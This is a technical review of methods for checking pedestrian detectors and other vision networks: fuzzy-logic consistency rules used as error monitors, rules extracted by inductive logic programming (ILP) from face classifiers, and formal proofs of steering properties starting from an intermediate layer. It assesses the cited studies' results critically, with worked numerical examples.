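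A further correction, the Laplace approximation, accounts for uncertainty in the weights. Ordinary training produces one set of weights, although slightly different weights might fit the labels almost as well. The method places a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights. This distribution is wider in directions where the loss curves less, because the data constrain the weights less there. The model's confidence is then an average over the distribution.

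Suppose the trained weights give a sum of 3 at some pixel, which the sigmoid turns into 0.95. If other plausible weights would give 1 or 5 with equal probability, the sigmoid values are 0.73 and 0.99, and their average is 0.86. Calculating the full distribution over weights would be impractical for a whole detector, but a concept model has only one weight per filter.

For models trained with cross-entropy, this correction helped only slightly. The calibrated monitor was usually slightly better on whole images. On single pixels, it found more of the missed areas but raised more false alarms, so the overall score hardly changed.

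Mask quality limits the monitor more than calibration does. Each cell in the table gives the set IoU at a cut-off of 0.5, then at the best cut-off.

| Body part | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.30 / 0.34 |
| Leg | 0.26 / 0.33 | 0.25 / 0.31 |
| Arm | 0.25 / 0.33 | 0.24 / 0.31 |
| Ankle | 0.13 / 0.21 | 0.06 / 0.14 |
| Wrist | 0.12 / 0.18 | 0.07 / 0.15 |

The models for arms and legs overlap the same regions as those for wrists and ankles, so the rule does not depend on the small joints alone.

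### From pixels to whole images

So that a single bad pixel would not flag a whole image, the researchers averaged the alarms in a window of 33 by 33 pixels, moved the window across the image, and took the highest average as the image's alarm. They chose 33 pixels because it is roughly the height of a head in the test photographs. One pixel with a full alarm adds less than 0.001 to the average, whereas a block of 20 by 20 such pixels fills 400 of the window's 1,089 pixels and adds about 0.37.

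The window has a drawback for thin body parts. The training labels drew limbs as lines 5 per cent as wide as the person is tall, so the leg of a person 200 pixels tall is 10 pixels wide. Even if every pixel of this leg raises a full alarm, the leg fills only about 30 per cent of the window, so it cannot reach the default threshold of 0.5 by itself. This may help explain why the best threshold in the experiments was always far from 0.5.

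The researchers used the same window to decide which images were really faulty. A pixel counts as missed if it lies inside a person's annotated box but the detector gives it a person score below 0.5. An image counts as faulty if at least half of the pixels in any window are missed. An image can therefore be faulty even if the detector finds everyone in it. For example, if a predicted box stops 17 pixels short of a person's annotated edge over a height of 33 pixels, the missed strip fills just over half of a window.

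The number of images that count as faulty depends heavily on the window size. In the supplement, 95 per cent of the 2,693 test images count as faulty if a single missed pixel is enough. The share falls to 49 per cent with a 17-pixel window and to 27.7 per cent with a 33-pixel window.

### Finding odd cases and comparing networks

Schwalbe and colleagues looked for odd cases in the test set by inspecting the images with the highest average alarm. They averaged only over pixels with an alarm above 0.001, which leaves out most of the background.

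The researchers found that Mask R-CNN sometimes drew boxes that were too small around people whose visible parts were separated by an obstacle or their own limbs. The network also seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. EfficientDet D1 missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden, for example by an object or the edge of the picture. Engineers can use such findings to decide what to add to the training data, such as more people partly covered by obstacles. The researchers report no counts, so we don't know how common each failure is. Someone who inspected a random sample of the detector's misses might have noticed the same patterns.

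To compare the networks, the researchers averaged the rule's truth value over all pixels in the test set. Mask R-CNN scored between 0.991 and 0.994, depending on the logic and calibration, and EfficientDet D1 between 0.975 and 0.988. Both networks scored close to 1 because the rule holds trivially on the background, so the average alarm, which is 1 minus the score, is more informative. EfficientDet's average alarm was two to three times as high as Mask R-CNN's in every version of the rule tested.

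Part of this difference may come from confidence alone. Suppose both detectors find a person whose leg has a concept value of 0.9, but one gives the person a score of 0.95 and the other 0.6. In Łukasiewicz logic, the rule value is 1 for the first detector and 0.7 for the second, so the less confident detector gets an alarm of 0.3 although it missed nobody. EfficientDet's concept masks were also worse, and poor masks can lower the rule value by marking limbs where there are none.

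The two networks rank in the same order on ordinary accuracy as on the consistency score. Over the test set, Mask R-CNN's person boxes had a set IoU of 0.81 with the annotated boxes, compared with 0.68 for EfficientDet D1. Two networks are too few to tell whether the consistency score adds any information beyond accuracy. A pair with similar accuracy but different consistency would be a better test.

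### Testing the monitor against a constant alarm

A monitor must raise an alarm when the detector is wrong and only then, so ranking networks is not enough. In the intended use, the vehicle could ignore alarms far from its path or discard only the suspicious part of a detection. Schwalbe also suggests that an alarm could start an alternative computation or lower the confidence of the result for later stages. The experiments used photographs from MS COCO rather than driving data.

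The researchers say that the method can "uncover a substantial proportion" of detection errors with a single rule. Their results for single pixels look good, even though the rule covers only some body parts and cannot respond to a missed torso. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen missed pixel gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen other pixel, with 0.5 being chance. It was about 0.83 for Mask R-CNN and 0.84 to 0.85 for EfficientDet D1.

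AUC does not depend on how rare errors are, but the share of alarms that are false does. Mask R-CNN's person mask was correct for 95.6 per cent of pixels, so missed pixels make up at most 4.4 per cent. A threshold might catch 70 per cent of these and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the other pixels, which is plausible for an AUC of 0.83. Fewer than a quarter of the flagged pixels would then be real misses.

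On whole images, AUC was lower, at 0.62 to 0.63 for Mask R-CNN and 0.67 to 0.70 for EfficientDet D1. The researchers also report F-scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of faulty images that raise an alarm):

F_β = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall).

F1 weighs precision and recall equally, F10 favours recall, and F0.1 favours precision. The published best values use the threshold that scored highest on the test images themselves, so they are biased upwards.

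Schwalbe and colleagues do not compare these scores with a monitor that raises an alarm on every image. Such a monitor has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.277, the share of images that are faulty. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.277 / 1.277 = 0.43, and its F10 is 101 × 0.277 / 28.7 = 0.975.

| Score | Mask R-CNN, alarm on every image (calculated) | Mask R-CNN, best published | EfficientDet D1, alarm on every image (calculated) | EfficientDet D1, best published |
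|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| F10 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| F0.1 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.90 |

For Mask R-CNN, the rule therefore adds almost nothing if the aim is to catch nearly every faulty image. It helps more when precision matters. If the monitor catches at least a tenth of the faulty images, an F0.1 of 0.49 corresponds to a precision of about 50 per cent, compared with 28 per cent by chance.

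The calculated values for EfficientDet D1 are based on the assumption that 58 per cent of its images were faulty. The study gives only 27.7 per cent, with no indication in the text or supplement of which detector this figure belongs to. It may not apply to both, because each detector misses different people.

A monitor can always lower its threshold until it flags every image, so its best F10 score is at least that of a constant alarm. The best F10 for EfficientDet was 0.993, so at most about 60 per cent of its images were faulty. All six versions of the monitor (three logics, each before and after calibration) reached this same score, as one would expect if each scored best by flagging every image. In that case, 58 per cent of the images were faulty.

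A 27.7 per cent share of faulty images is inconsistent with an F10 of 0.993. The monitor would have to catch nearly every faulty image while flagging no more than about 29 per cent of the sound ones. That would require an AUC of at least 0.71, and the highest published value is 0.696. The 27.7 per cent figure is consistent with the results for Mask R-CNN, whose best F10 is exactly what a monitor that flags every image would score at this rate.

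EfficientDet D1 may have more faulty images partly because it is less accurate, but the test is also stricter for it. The researchers used the same 33-pixel window for both detectors, although they resized images to 640 by 640 pixels for EfficientDet D1 and to 400 by 400 for Mask R-CNN. The window covers 5 per cent of the image's width for EfficientDet D1 and 8 per cent for Mask R-CNN, so a smaller error is enough to make an image faulty for EfficientDet D1. The two monitors' results on whole images are therefore not directly comparable.

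These calculations change the meaning of a result that the study highlights for EfficientDet D1, a precision of at least 0.60 at a recall of at least 0.98. If 584 of 1,000 images are faulty, a monitor with these values flags about 954 images, 572 faulty and 382 not. It misses 12 faulty images and leaves only 34 of the 416 others unflagged. The result would be somewhat better if fewer images were faulty than assumed.

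The study's other highlighted result for EfficientDet D1 is more convincing. With a stricter threshold, the monitor reached a precision of at least 0.95 at a recall of at least 0.1. In the same example, it would flag about 61 images, 58 of them correctly. This would help with choosing images to inspect by hand, but a vehicle that relied on it would get no warning for nine out of ten faulty images.

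Fuzzy logic improved the monitor mainly when the alarm threshold was untuned. At the default threshold of 0.5, it raised F1 from about 0.15 to as much as 0.30 for Mask R-CNN and from 0.42 to 0.59 for EfficientDet D1. With the best threshold for each version, the gain in F1 was about 0.01 or less. Schwalbe and colleagues also report a substantial gain where precision matters most, but only Mask R-CNN showed one. Its F0.1, which weights precision heavily, rose from 0.42 to 0.49, while EfficientDet D1 had an F0.1 of about 0.90 with either kind of logic.

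### A person should have a body part

The limb rule cannot flag a person box drawn on an empty part of the street, because the rule holds wherever the concept models find no body part. To catch such false positives, the researchers reversed the rule, so that at least one pixel in every person box should show a body part. They counted a box as a false positive if its person score was above 0.5 and the annotated boxes covered less than 20 per cent of its area.

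Such boxes made up only 1.6 per cent of Mask R-CNN's predicted boxes and 0.03 per cent of EfficientDet's. For Mask R-CNN, AUC was 0.93. The best F1 was 0.25, compared with 0.03 for flagging every box, and the best F10 was 0.85, compared with 0.62. The reversed rule therefore beats flagging every box far more clearly than the limb rule does. It is still imprecise. At an F1 of 0.25, about one in six alarms is correct if the monitor catches half of the false positives.

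The definition of a false positive may also have made the task easier. The alarm for a box can never exceed the box's person score, so a box with a score of 0.2 gets an alarm of at most 0.2. By definition, that box also never counts as a false positive. If the evaluation included many low-scoring boxes, as the very low error rates suggest, they would raise AUC without testing whether the concept models recognise body parts.

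EfficientDet's results are less stable. Its AUC ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 depending on the logic. Only 3 in every 10,000 boxes were false positives, and the best F1 was 0.12. For both detectors, the monitor worked poorly on very small boxes, which the researchers attribute to the fixed window and the rarity of errors. Small boxes are common in traffic because distant pedestrians appear small.

### What limits the rule, and how to search for breaches

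Schwalbe and colleagues state that their results depend on the rules and on the concept models, which biased examples can distort. Rules about anatomy can contain assumptions about what people look like, so the check may protect some people less well than others. A person in a long coat, for instance, may show none of the five body parts clearly. The researchers also caution that a broken rule does not always mean a detection error.

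The measurements are also limited because the window does not adjust for how large a person appears, and body-part masks can still extend beyond the edge of a box.

Engineers can search for images that break a rule instead of waiting for one to appear in a test set. Dankworth and Schwalbe propose looking for the smallest change to an image that makes a concept-based rule false. Their example is a traffic-sign network that should obey "red and octagonal → stop sign". A standard attack makes a small change to the image that removes the "stop sign" output, and it can do this by also stopping the network from representing the sign as red. An attack on the rule has to remove the output while the network still represents the sign as red and octagonal.

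An attack on the limb rule makes the person disappear from the detector's output while its layers still represent the limbs. Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that the outputs that count as success for such an attack are a subset of those for a standard one, because the attack has to meet an additional condition. The fuzzy connectives make the search practical because their values mostly change smoothly, so an optimiser can follow the gradient of the rule's truth value back to the pixels.

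The paper presents this as work in progress and reports no experiments. According to the paper, retraining a network on the images the search finds should improve both its logical consistency and its resistance to attacks. The search could also break the rule by causing an error in the concept model. For example, a small change might make a lamp post activate the "leg" model, and the rule would then fail even though there is no pedestrian to miss.

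## Extracting a network's own rules and comparing them with the definition

Schwalbe and colleagues wrote the limb rule first and then measured how well two detectors followed it. Such a check can only find violations of rules that someone thought to write down. In the reverse procedure, a program learns a short set of readable rules that give the same outputs as the trained network, and a person compares these rules with domain knowledge. Researchers call the learned rules a surrogate model. In the thesis, Schwalbe presents surrogate models as an aid to manual inspection, which might reveal, for example, that a network has not captured typical spatial relations.

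Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, tried the procedure on networks that classify pictures by whether they show a correctly arranged face. The faces stand in for a driving task, and the study contains no road images. Its networks give one yes-or-no output per picture instead of drawing boxes around objects.

### Learning rules from examples

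Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a kind of machine learning that produces if-then rules. The learner receives background facts about a set of examples, each labeled positive if the rule's conclusion should hold for it and negative if it should not. It searches for rules that, together with the facts, imply every positive example and no negative one.

*ANDRE* (2026), a paper on a newer ILP method, uses a family tree as one of its test problems. The facts state who is whose parent, such as parent(a, c) and parent(c, e), and the positive examples are pairs of relatives, such as a and e. Two of the learned rules are

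related(X, Z) :- parent(X, Z)

related(X, Z) :- related(X, Y), related(Y, Z).

The sign ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and capital letters stand for any person. The first rule implies that a is related to c and that c is related to e. The second rule then implies that a is related to e, although no fact includes both a and e.

Rabold and colleagues used an ILP program called Aleph. It picks one positive example and combines all the facts about it into a single long rule, which usually covers few other examples. Aleph then looks for a shorter rule that uses only some of these conditions and covers more positive examples while still avoiding the negative ones. It removes the examples this rule covers and starts again with one of the rest.

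Such rules can express relations, which a heatmap of important pixels cannot. In an example from Rabold and colleagues, highlighting a building's windows does not distinguish a tower, where they are above each other, from a bungalow, where they are side by side.

### Faces with misplaced features

The researchers built the Picasso dataset by covering the features of photographed faces with a skin-like texture and pasting on eyes, noses and mouths cut from other pictures. The features are in their natural places in the positive class and mixed up in the negative class. Both classes contain pasted parts, so a network cannot tell them apart by detecting signs of pasting. Every picture has two eyes, a nose and a mouth, so the classes are meant to differ only in how these are arranged.

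Rabold and colleagues tested AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50, three classifiers pre-trained on ImageNet. They retrained the later layers of each network on 18,002 Picasso pictures. Each network then correctly classified more than 99 per cent of 1,998 test pictures, half of which showed a correct face.

The researchers fitted linear concept models for eyes, nose and mouth in each network. Repeated fits gave different concept vectors, so they trained 15 models per concept and layer, scaled the vectors to length 1 and averaged them. They kept the best layer for each concept. The set IoU of the resulting masks was modest, above 0.22 in every case and 0.35 for eyes in VGG16. These values cannot be compared directly with those for body parts in street detectors, because the target here was the positions where the model's window lies over the part, instead of the part's outline.

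### From masks to facts

A small program converts the masks into the facts that Aleph needs. It keeps the largest connected area in the nose mask and in the mouth mask, and the two largest in the eye mask. It takes the center of each area's bounding box as the part's position, so a mask can be far too large and still give the right position. For example, if a true area of 20 by 20 pixels lies in the middle of a predicted area of 40 by 40, the IoU is only 0.25, but the position is exact.

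Suppose that in one picture the nose area extends from column 98 to column 126 and from row 115 to row 145, counted from the top. Its midpoint is column 112, row 130. With made-up values for the other parts, the program has these positions:

| Part | Column | Row |
|---|---|---|
| Eye 1 | 80 | 90 |
| Eye 2 | 144 | 90 |
| Nose | 112 | 130 |
| Mouth | 112 | 165 |

One part counts as above another if it is higher up and the horizontal distance between them is at most twice the vertical distance. The rule for "left of" is the same with the directions exchanged. Eye 1 is 40 rows higher than the nose and 32 columns to its left, so it is both above the nose and left of it. The nose is directly above the mouth. The program writes these results as facts, such as contains(picture, nose1), isa(nose1, nose) and above(nose1, mouth1). Aleph treats anything missing from these facts as false.

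The rule that Aleph learned for VGG16 is

face(F) :- contains(F, A), isa(A, nose), contains(F, B), isa(B, mouth), above(A, B), contains(F, C), above(C, A).

In words, a picture shows a face if it has a nose above a mouth and some third part above the nose. The example picture satisfies this, with either eye as the third part. If the nose and mouth swap places, there is no longer a fact that the nose is above the mouth, so the rule classifies the picture as "not a face".

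Aleph learned the rules from 100 of the test pictures, 50 from each class. The network's output determined each picture's class, even where it was wrong. The researchers chose the pictures with confidence closest to 0.5 to get examples near the network's decision boundary. The selection still included pictures with a confidence of 0 or 1, so the networks must have given most of the test set a confidence of 0 or 1.

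### Comparing the rules with the definition of a face

Fidelity is the share of pictures that the surrogate and the network classify the same way. All three rules require a nose and a mouth, and the table lists their other conditions. The last column is derived from the published percentages.

| Network | Further conditions | Fidelity | Disagreements in 1,998 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Nose above mouth; a third part above the nose | 99.60% | 8 |
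| ResNeXt-50 | Same as VGG16 | 99.75% | 5 |
| AlexNet | A third part above the nose, above the mouth and left of the nose | 99.05% | 19 |

Compared with ordinary knowledge of faces, these rules are incomplete because they do not require a second eye. A picture with only one eye would count as a face, but the dataset contains no such picture, so the learner could classify the examples without this condition.

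AlexNet's rule also does not require the nose to be above the mouth. It correctly rejects the example picture with nose and mouth exchanged, but only because of the spacing. The nose in that picture is 75 rows below eye 1 and 32 columns to its right. Since 75 is more than twice 32, the eye does not count as left of the nose. If the eyes were 76 columns apart instead of 64, the horizontal distance would be 38, the eye would count as left of the nose, and the rule would accept a face with its nose below its mouth.

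This gap alone does not show a defect in AlexNet, because several rules may separate the same 100 pictures and Aleph returns the one its search ranks highest. An engineer could test the network on new pictures with widely spaced eyes and swapped features. If AlexNet accepts them, the rule has helped find a real fault. Otherwise, the rule is an incomplete description of the network.

### What high fidelity establishes

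The published values show that a short, readable rule can predict how the networks classify pictures of this kind. It is harder to tell whether the rules describe the networks or only the dataset. Each network misclassified fewer than 1 per cent of the test pictures, or at most 19. A person who had never seen the network could write down the correct definition of a Picasso face. If applied to correct facts about each picture, that definition would also disagree with the network on at most 19 pictures, a fidelity of about 99.05 per cent or more. All three learned rules have fidelities in this range.

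The pictures that a network got wrong are the informative ones, since a rule that describes the network should repeat its mistakes. Rabold and colleagues do not report the rules' results on these pictures separately. They also do not say that they left the 100 learning pictures out of the fidelity test, but this matters less, because fidelity on the other 1,898 pictures would be 99.58 per cent even if all 8 disagreements between VGG16 and its rule were among them.

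A rule that matches the network's outputs may also fail to describe how the network computes them. The concept masks come from the network's layers, but the relation "above" comes from a program that compares coordinates. The experiment does not show that a later layer performs this comparison. The rules can refer only to eyes, noses and mouths because the researchers supplied no other concepts. If a network relied on the pattern of shadow around a correctly placed nose, Aleph could still find a rule about noses and mouths that matched its outputs. Rabold and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether their concepts cover what the networks use.

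Errors in the masks add further uncertainty. If the nose model marks the mouth in a correct face, the facts put the nose too low and the rule rejects a picture that the network classified correctly. An inspector who sees only the outputs of the rule and the network cannot tell whether the rule or the facts are wrong. Mask errors must have been rare on the Picasso pictures, or fidelity would have been lower, but the same group's results for wrists and ankles in ordinary photographs suggest that they would be more common there.

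### Rules that expose a network's habits

The Bamberg group later developed a successor called CoReX, described in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024). CoReX treats individual filters in the last convolutional layer as concepts. It traces the class score back through the network to find which filters contributed most and where in the picture, then passes the positions to Aleph. It doesn't need labelled masks, but a person still has to look at examples and name each filter.

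One of their networks sorts photographs of faces into "female" and "male". The largest group of pictures that the rules assign to "female" mostly shows eyes above a smiling mouth. Smiling is not part of the definition of "female" and probably reflects how people posed. Another rule depended on an artefact at the border of a picture. Comparing these rules with common knowledge exposed something questionable, unlike the same comparison for the almost perfect Picasso networks.

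This network also made enough mistakes to properly test the rules' fidelity to it. It misclassified 57 of 400 test photographs, and the rules' classifications differed from the network's on only one, so the rules reproduced nearly all its errors. However, judging by the published counts, Aleph learned the rules from the same 400 photographs. When Aleph finds no general rule for an example, it stores the example itself, so some of the agreement may come from stored examples.

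Finzel and colleagues also switched off the filters named in the rules to see whether the networks needed them. On Picasso test pictures, the network's F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.67. F1 did not change for teapots and vases or for test images of tissue, although the rules' fidelity was above 0.99 in both cases. Other filters may have carried the same information, but the test gave no evidence that the networks for these two tasks depend on the concepts in the rules.

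In a small study, four bird experts ranked explanations for a bird species classifier by how useful they were, and preferred a heatmap combined with a verbal rule to either alone. Their agreement was moderate for sparrows (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance) and weak for blackbirds (0.18). The study did not test whether the experts could spot a faulty network.

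### Towards road scenes

The original procedure assumes that each picture contains exactly one nose, one mouth and two eyes, each of roughly constant size. A street scene may contain any number of pedestrians at any distance, some half hidden. Rabold and colleagues suggest separate concept models for different sizes and a method that allows a variable number of parts, but they tested neither.

Rules extracted from newer networks have been less expressive than the face rules. Transformers spread information over the whole image, which makes it harder to locate a concept. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the method NeSyViT replaces a transformer's final layer with a newly trained layer of on-off concepts and learns rules from those. The rules therefore describe a modified network. The concepts also apply to the whole image and have no positions,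 so it cannot derive relations such as "above" or "left of" from them.

Other researchers learn rules about images without examining what a particular network has learned. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) derives relational rules directly from pictures, including artificial patterns of simple shapes, and leaves rules with spatial information to future work. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) builds short programs that separate two sets of images, using facts supplied by a vision-language model. *Visual Commonsense Driven Knowledge Refinements for Scene Graph Generation* (2026) uses directions such as "above" and "left", which it mines from human annotations. An engineer could use such rules as a source of domain knowledge to compare with a network.

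*Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) constructs rules for German road signs from training examples, for instance that a certain warning sign is red and triangular and carries the symbol for a narrowing road. These rules describe attributes of a single sign, not relations between objects. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) instead tunes a driving model with rules that people wrote from the UK Highway Code.

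None of these studies extracts spatial rules from the layers of a driving detector, so they provide no evidence that the method used in the face experiment would scale to driving detectors. A convincing trial would need a detector that makes enough errors for researchers to tell whether an extracted rule describes the detector or only restates the labels.

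## Proving a property from an intermediate layer onward

A formal proof covers every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody has run, unlike a score on test images such as the one for the limb rule. The program that attempts the proof usually searches for a violation. For the rule "if the road bends right, the network never steers far left", a violation would be an input that shows a right-hand bend and produces a far-left output. If the program shows that the set contains no such input, the rule holds for that set. If it finds one, the engineer can examine it as a counterexample. The search can also run out of time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compare programs of this kind and still call neural network verification an open problem. They also point out that many of the methods assume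 exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results, so the outcome for a borderline input can depend on how the network runs.

### Why proofs from pixels are hard

A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, and a perception network may have millions of neurons. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) did carry out proofs from the pixels onward in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, but for small steering networks in a driving simulator. These networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs, units that leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with 0.

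Describing the set of inputs is a separate problem, which Ghalan and colleagues consider the real limit on formal methods in driving. They paired a clear image with a foggy, dark or low-sun image from the same camera position and ran the verifier on every mixture of the two. A single number between 0 (clear) and 1 (full fog, for example) describes each mixture. On one simulated road, they covered all mixtures at 133 positions within minutes.

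For a network trained only in clear conditions, full fog shifted the average steering by 0.69 times the tolerance, while fog at a strength of 0.41 shifted it by 1.01 times the tolerance. A test in full fog alone would have missed this peak. The researchers use the peak to explain why the network left its lane in fog, but those laps took place in full fog, where the calculated shift was within the tolerance. They ran no laps at a strength of 0.41.

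"The road bends right" has no simple definition in pixel values, so it is hard to state as a condition on the network's input. An engineer could instead check the network on every possible combination of pixel values. Cheng, Huang and colleagues report in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (DATE 2020) that this always produces counterexamples, but experts reject them because they look too unlike real camera images, some having no texture at all.

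### Splitting the Audi network

Cheng and colleagues studied a network from Audi that reads a camera image and outputs the vehicle's next waypoint and orientation. It is a backup for the usual system, which first detects objects and lane markings.

To define the input property, people label images by whether the road bends right, and an engineer trains a classifier to recognise the bend from the values in a layer near the network's output. This classifier is called an input property characterizer. It does the same job as a concept model, but its output becomes a condition in a proof.

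Starting the proof at an intermediate layer also makes it much smaller, because the program can ignore all the earlier layers. The characterizer and the network's remaining layers both take the same neuron values as input, and every image produces some combination of these values. If no combination makes the characterizer indicate a right-hand bend while the remaining layers steer far left, no image can do so either.

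A proof that starts at an intermediate layer needs limits on that layer's neuron values, because most combinations of values never occur. An engineer can calculate limits that hold for every possible image, but they may be too wide for the proof to succeed. Cheng and colleagues instead ran the training images through the network and recorded each neuron's lowest and highest values. The proof assumes that values will stay within these ranges on the road, so a monitor raises a warning if one falls outside its range while the vehicle is driving.

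This is called assume-guarantee reasoning. The proof guarantees the rule as long as the assumption holds, and the monitor checks whether it does.

### An example with two neurons

Suppose the chosen layer has only two neurons. In the training data, n₁ ranged from −0.1 to 0.6 and n₂ from 0 to 0.8. The rest of the network computes the steering angle in degrees, with positive values to the left:

steering = 11 − 10 n₁ − 20 n₂.

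If the recorded ranges are the only limits, the output is largest when both neurons are at their lowest values, where it is 11 + 1 − 0 = 12 degrees to the left.

Now suppose the characterizer is linear and reports a right-hand bend when

n₁ + n₂ ≥ 0.8.

This inequality excludes the previous worst case, whose sum is −0.1. The network now steers furthest left when the sum is the smallest allowed and as much of it as possible is in n₁, which has the smaller effect on the steering. That gives n₁ = 0.6 and n₂ = 0.2, and an output of 11 − 6 − 4 = 1 degree to the left.

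If "far left" means more than 5 degrees, this proves that the network never steers far left when the characterizer reports a right-hand bend. The proof still allows an output of 1 degree to the left, so it does not show that the network always steers right in such a bend.

However, perhaps no image produces 0.6 and 0.2 together. Separate ranges allow every combination of individually plausible values, including ones that never occur. Cheng and colleagues found that this often made the set far too large, so in some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. If n₁ never exceeded n₂ by more than 0.1 in the training data, the worst case becomes n₁ = 0.45 and n₂ = 0.35. The output is then 11 − 4.5 − 7 = −0.5, so the network always steers at least slightly right.

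| Conditions | Worst case (n₁, n₂) | Largest output |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded ranges | −0.1, 0 | 12 degrees left |
| Ranges and characterizer | 0.6, 0.2 | 1 degree left |
| Ranges, characterizer and recorded difference | 0.45, 0.35 | 0.5 degrees right |

The example is easy because every condition is linear. In the Audi network, the layers near the output also contain ReLUs. A ReLU is linear in each of two cases, depending on whether its input is positive, so the program adds a 0-or-1 variable for each ReLU to record which case applies. This makes it a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. With 50 ReLUs there are about 10¹⁵ combinations of cases. A solver can rule out many of them at once, but it still helps to start near the output, where fewer ReLUs remain to be encoded.

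### What the proofs covered

The training data came from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, with variations in weather and lane. Under the assumption about neuron values, Cheng and colleagues proved that the network cannot suggest steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead in such a bend.

The property they proved is modest, since a network that steered straight ahead at every right-hand bend would satisfy it and still leave the lane. The researchers suspect that the second proof failed mainly because of a limitation of the network. The recorded set may also have contained combinations that no image produces, as in the example. A real image of a right-hand bend for which the network outputs "straight ahead" would settle the question, but they do not report one. They also do not report the size of the network, the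 accuracy of the characterizers or the time the proofs took.

For some other properties, the method failed before any proof could begin. A characterizer for vehicles in adjacent lanes performed little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues explain that a network with a small output tends to discard information unrelated to that output in its last layers. Those layers may have discarded information about other vehicles because it had little influence on the waypoint.

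This makes the choice of layer a compromise. An earlier layer may still contain information about other vehicles, but the proof then has to cover more of the network. If the waypoint should depend on a vehicle in the next lane, the failed characterizer also gives an engineer reason to ask whether the network takes that vehicle into account at all.

### Where the guarantee becomes statistical

The proof covers only images in which the characterizer detects a right-hand bend. Cheng and colleagues first assume that a characterizer with no errors on the training data will make none on any other image, then consider what happens if it does. A false detection does not weaken the guarantee; it only makes the program check more cases than necessary. If the characterizer misses a bend, however, the rule should apply to that image but the proof does not cover it.

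Let γ be the probability that an image shows the property and the characterizer misses it. The guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, provided the network also behaves safely on any training images the characterizer missed.

This figure can overstate how well the guarantee covers right-hand bends, because γ is a share of all images, not just those showing such bends. Suppose 10 per cent of images show a right-hand bend and the characterizer misses 5 per cent of those. Then γ is 0.005 and the guarantee holds with probability 99.5 per cent, although it leaves out one right-hand bend in twenty. An engineer also has to estimate the miss rate from a sample. If the characterizer recognises all of 300 new bends, a miss rate of 1 per cent is still plausible, since a characterizer with that rate would recognise all 300 about 5 per cent of the time.

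The assumption about neuron values can fail too. If n₁ reaches 0.7 on the road, outside its assumed range, the proof does not apply to that image. The steering may still be correct, but it is not guaranteed, so the monitor has to raise a warning. Wider ranges would cause fewer warnings but make the rule harder to prove. Cheng and colleagues recommend such a monitor even without a proof, because an unusual value may show that the training data are incomplete or that the vehicle has left the conditions it was designed for.

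The monitor doesn't detect errors of the characterizer. A right-hand bend in heavy snow might produce neuron values within all the recorded ranges while the characterizer fails to recognise the bend. The monitor would raise no warning, even though the proof does not cover the image. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, stress that data from outside the intended operating conditions are important for designing monitors, but the Audi study took its ranges only from the training data.

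Other researchers use a statistical model of perception from the start. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) studied Boeing's TaxiNet, a network that helps guide aircraft along taxiways. They measured how often it gave each answer in each situation and used these frequencies in place of the network in a model of the whole system. The network estimated the aircraft's heading correctly on 91.25 per cent of bright images but only 53.87 per cent of dark ones, so they made a separate table of frequencies for each lighting condition.

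The method of Watson and colleagues gives the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline. It works for a network of any size and, unlike a proof about a waypoint, describes the behaviour of the whole system. But the result depends on how well the datasets represent real conditions. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, warn that rigid assumptions, such as fixed limits on perception errors, restrict the validity of many guarantees for vision-based systems.

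### Rules checked through a vision-language model

Each characterizer in the Audi study needed its own labelled images. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by taking concepts from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns images and text into vectors in the same space, and a matching image and caption should have a high cosine similarity. The vector for "metallic" is the average of CLIP's vectors for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object".

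The study tested ResNet18, an image classifier, on RIVAL10, a collection of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, including trucks, cars, cats and birds. The network assigns one class to each whole photograph and does not locate objects, so the study did not test a driving detector.

Their rules compare the strength of two concepts. For example, if the network predicts "truck", the image's vector should be more similar to "wheels" than to "ears". This checks whether the network's representation fits its answer, whereas the Audi rule checks whether the output is safe for a given kind of road. The researchers used the dataset's labels to decide which of 18 concepts were relevant to each class, then paired relevant concepts with irrelevant ones. This gave 522 comparisons, 72 of them for trucks. They tried to prove only those that held on more than 95 per cent of the training images.

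ResNet18 and CLIP use different spaces, so the rule also needs a translation between them. Mangal and colleagues fitted a map of the form

z = M w + d,

where w is ResNet18's vector for an image, z is the estimate of CLIP's vector for the same image, and the matrix M and the vector d come from fitting the map to the training images. Both vectors have 512 numbers.

Cosine similarity is not linear because it divides by the length of z, but in a comparison between "wheels" and "ears" this length appears on both sides and cancels. The comparison becomes a linear inequality in w, like the characterizer's condition in the two-neuron example. ResNet18 has only one linear layer after w, so the whole problem is linear, and the solver took at most a few seconds per rule.

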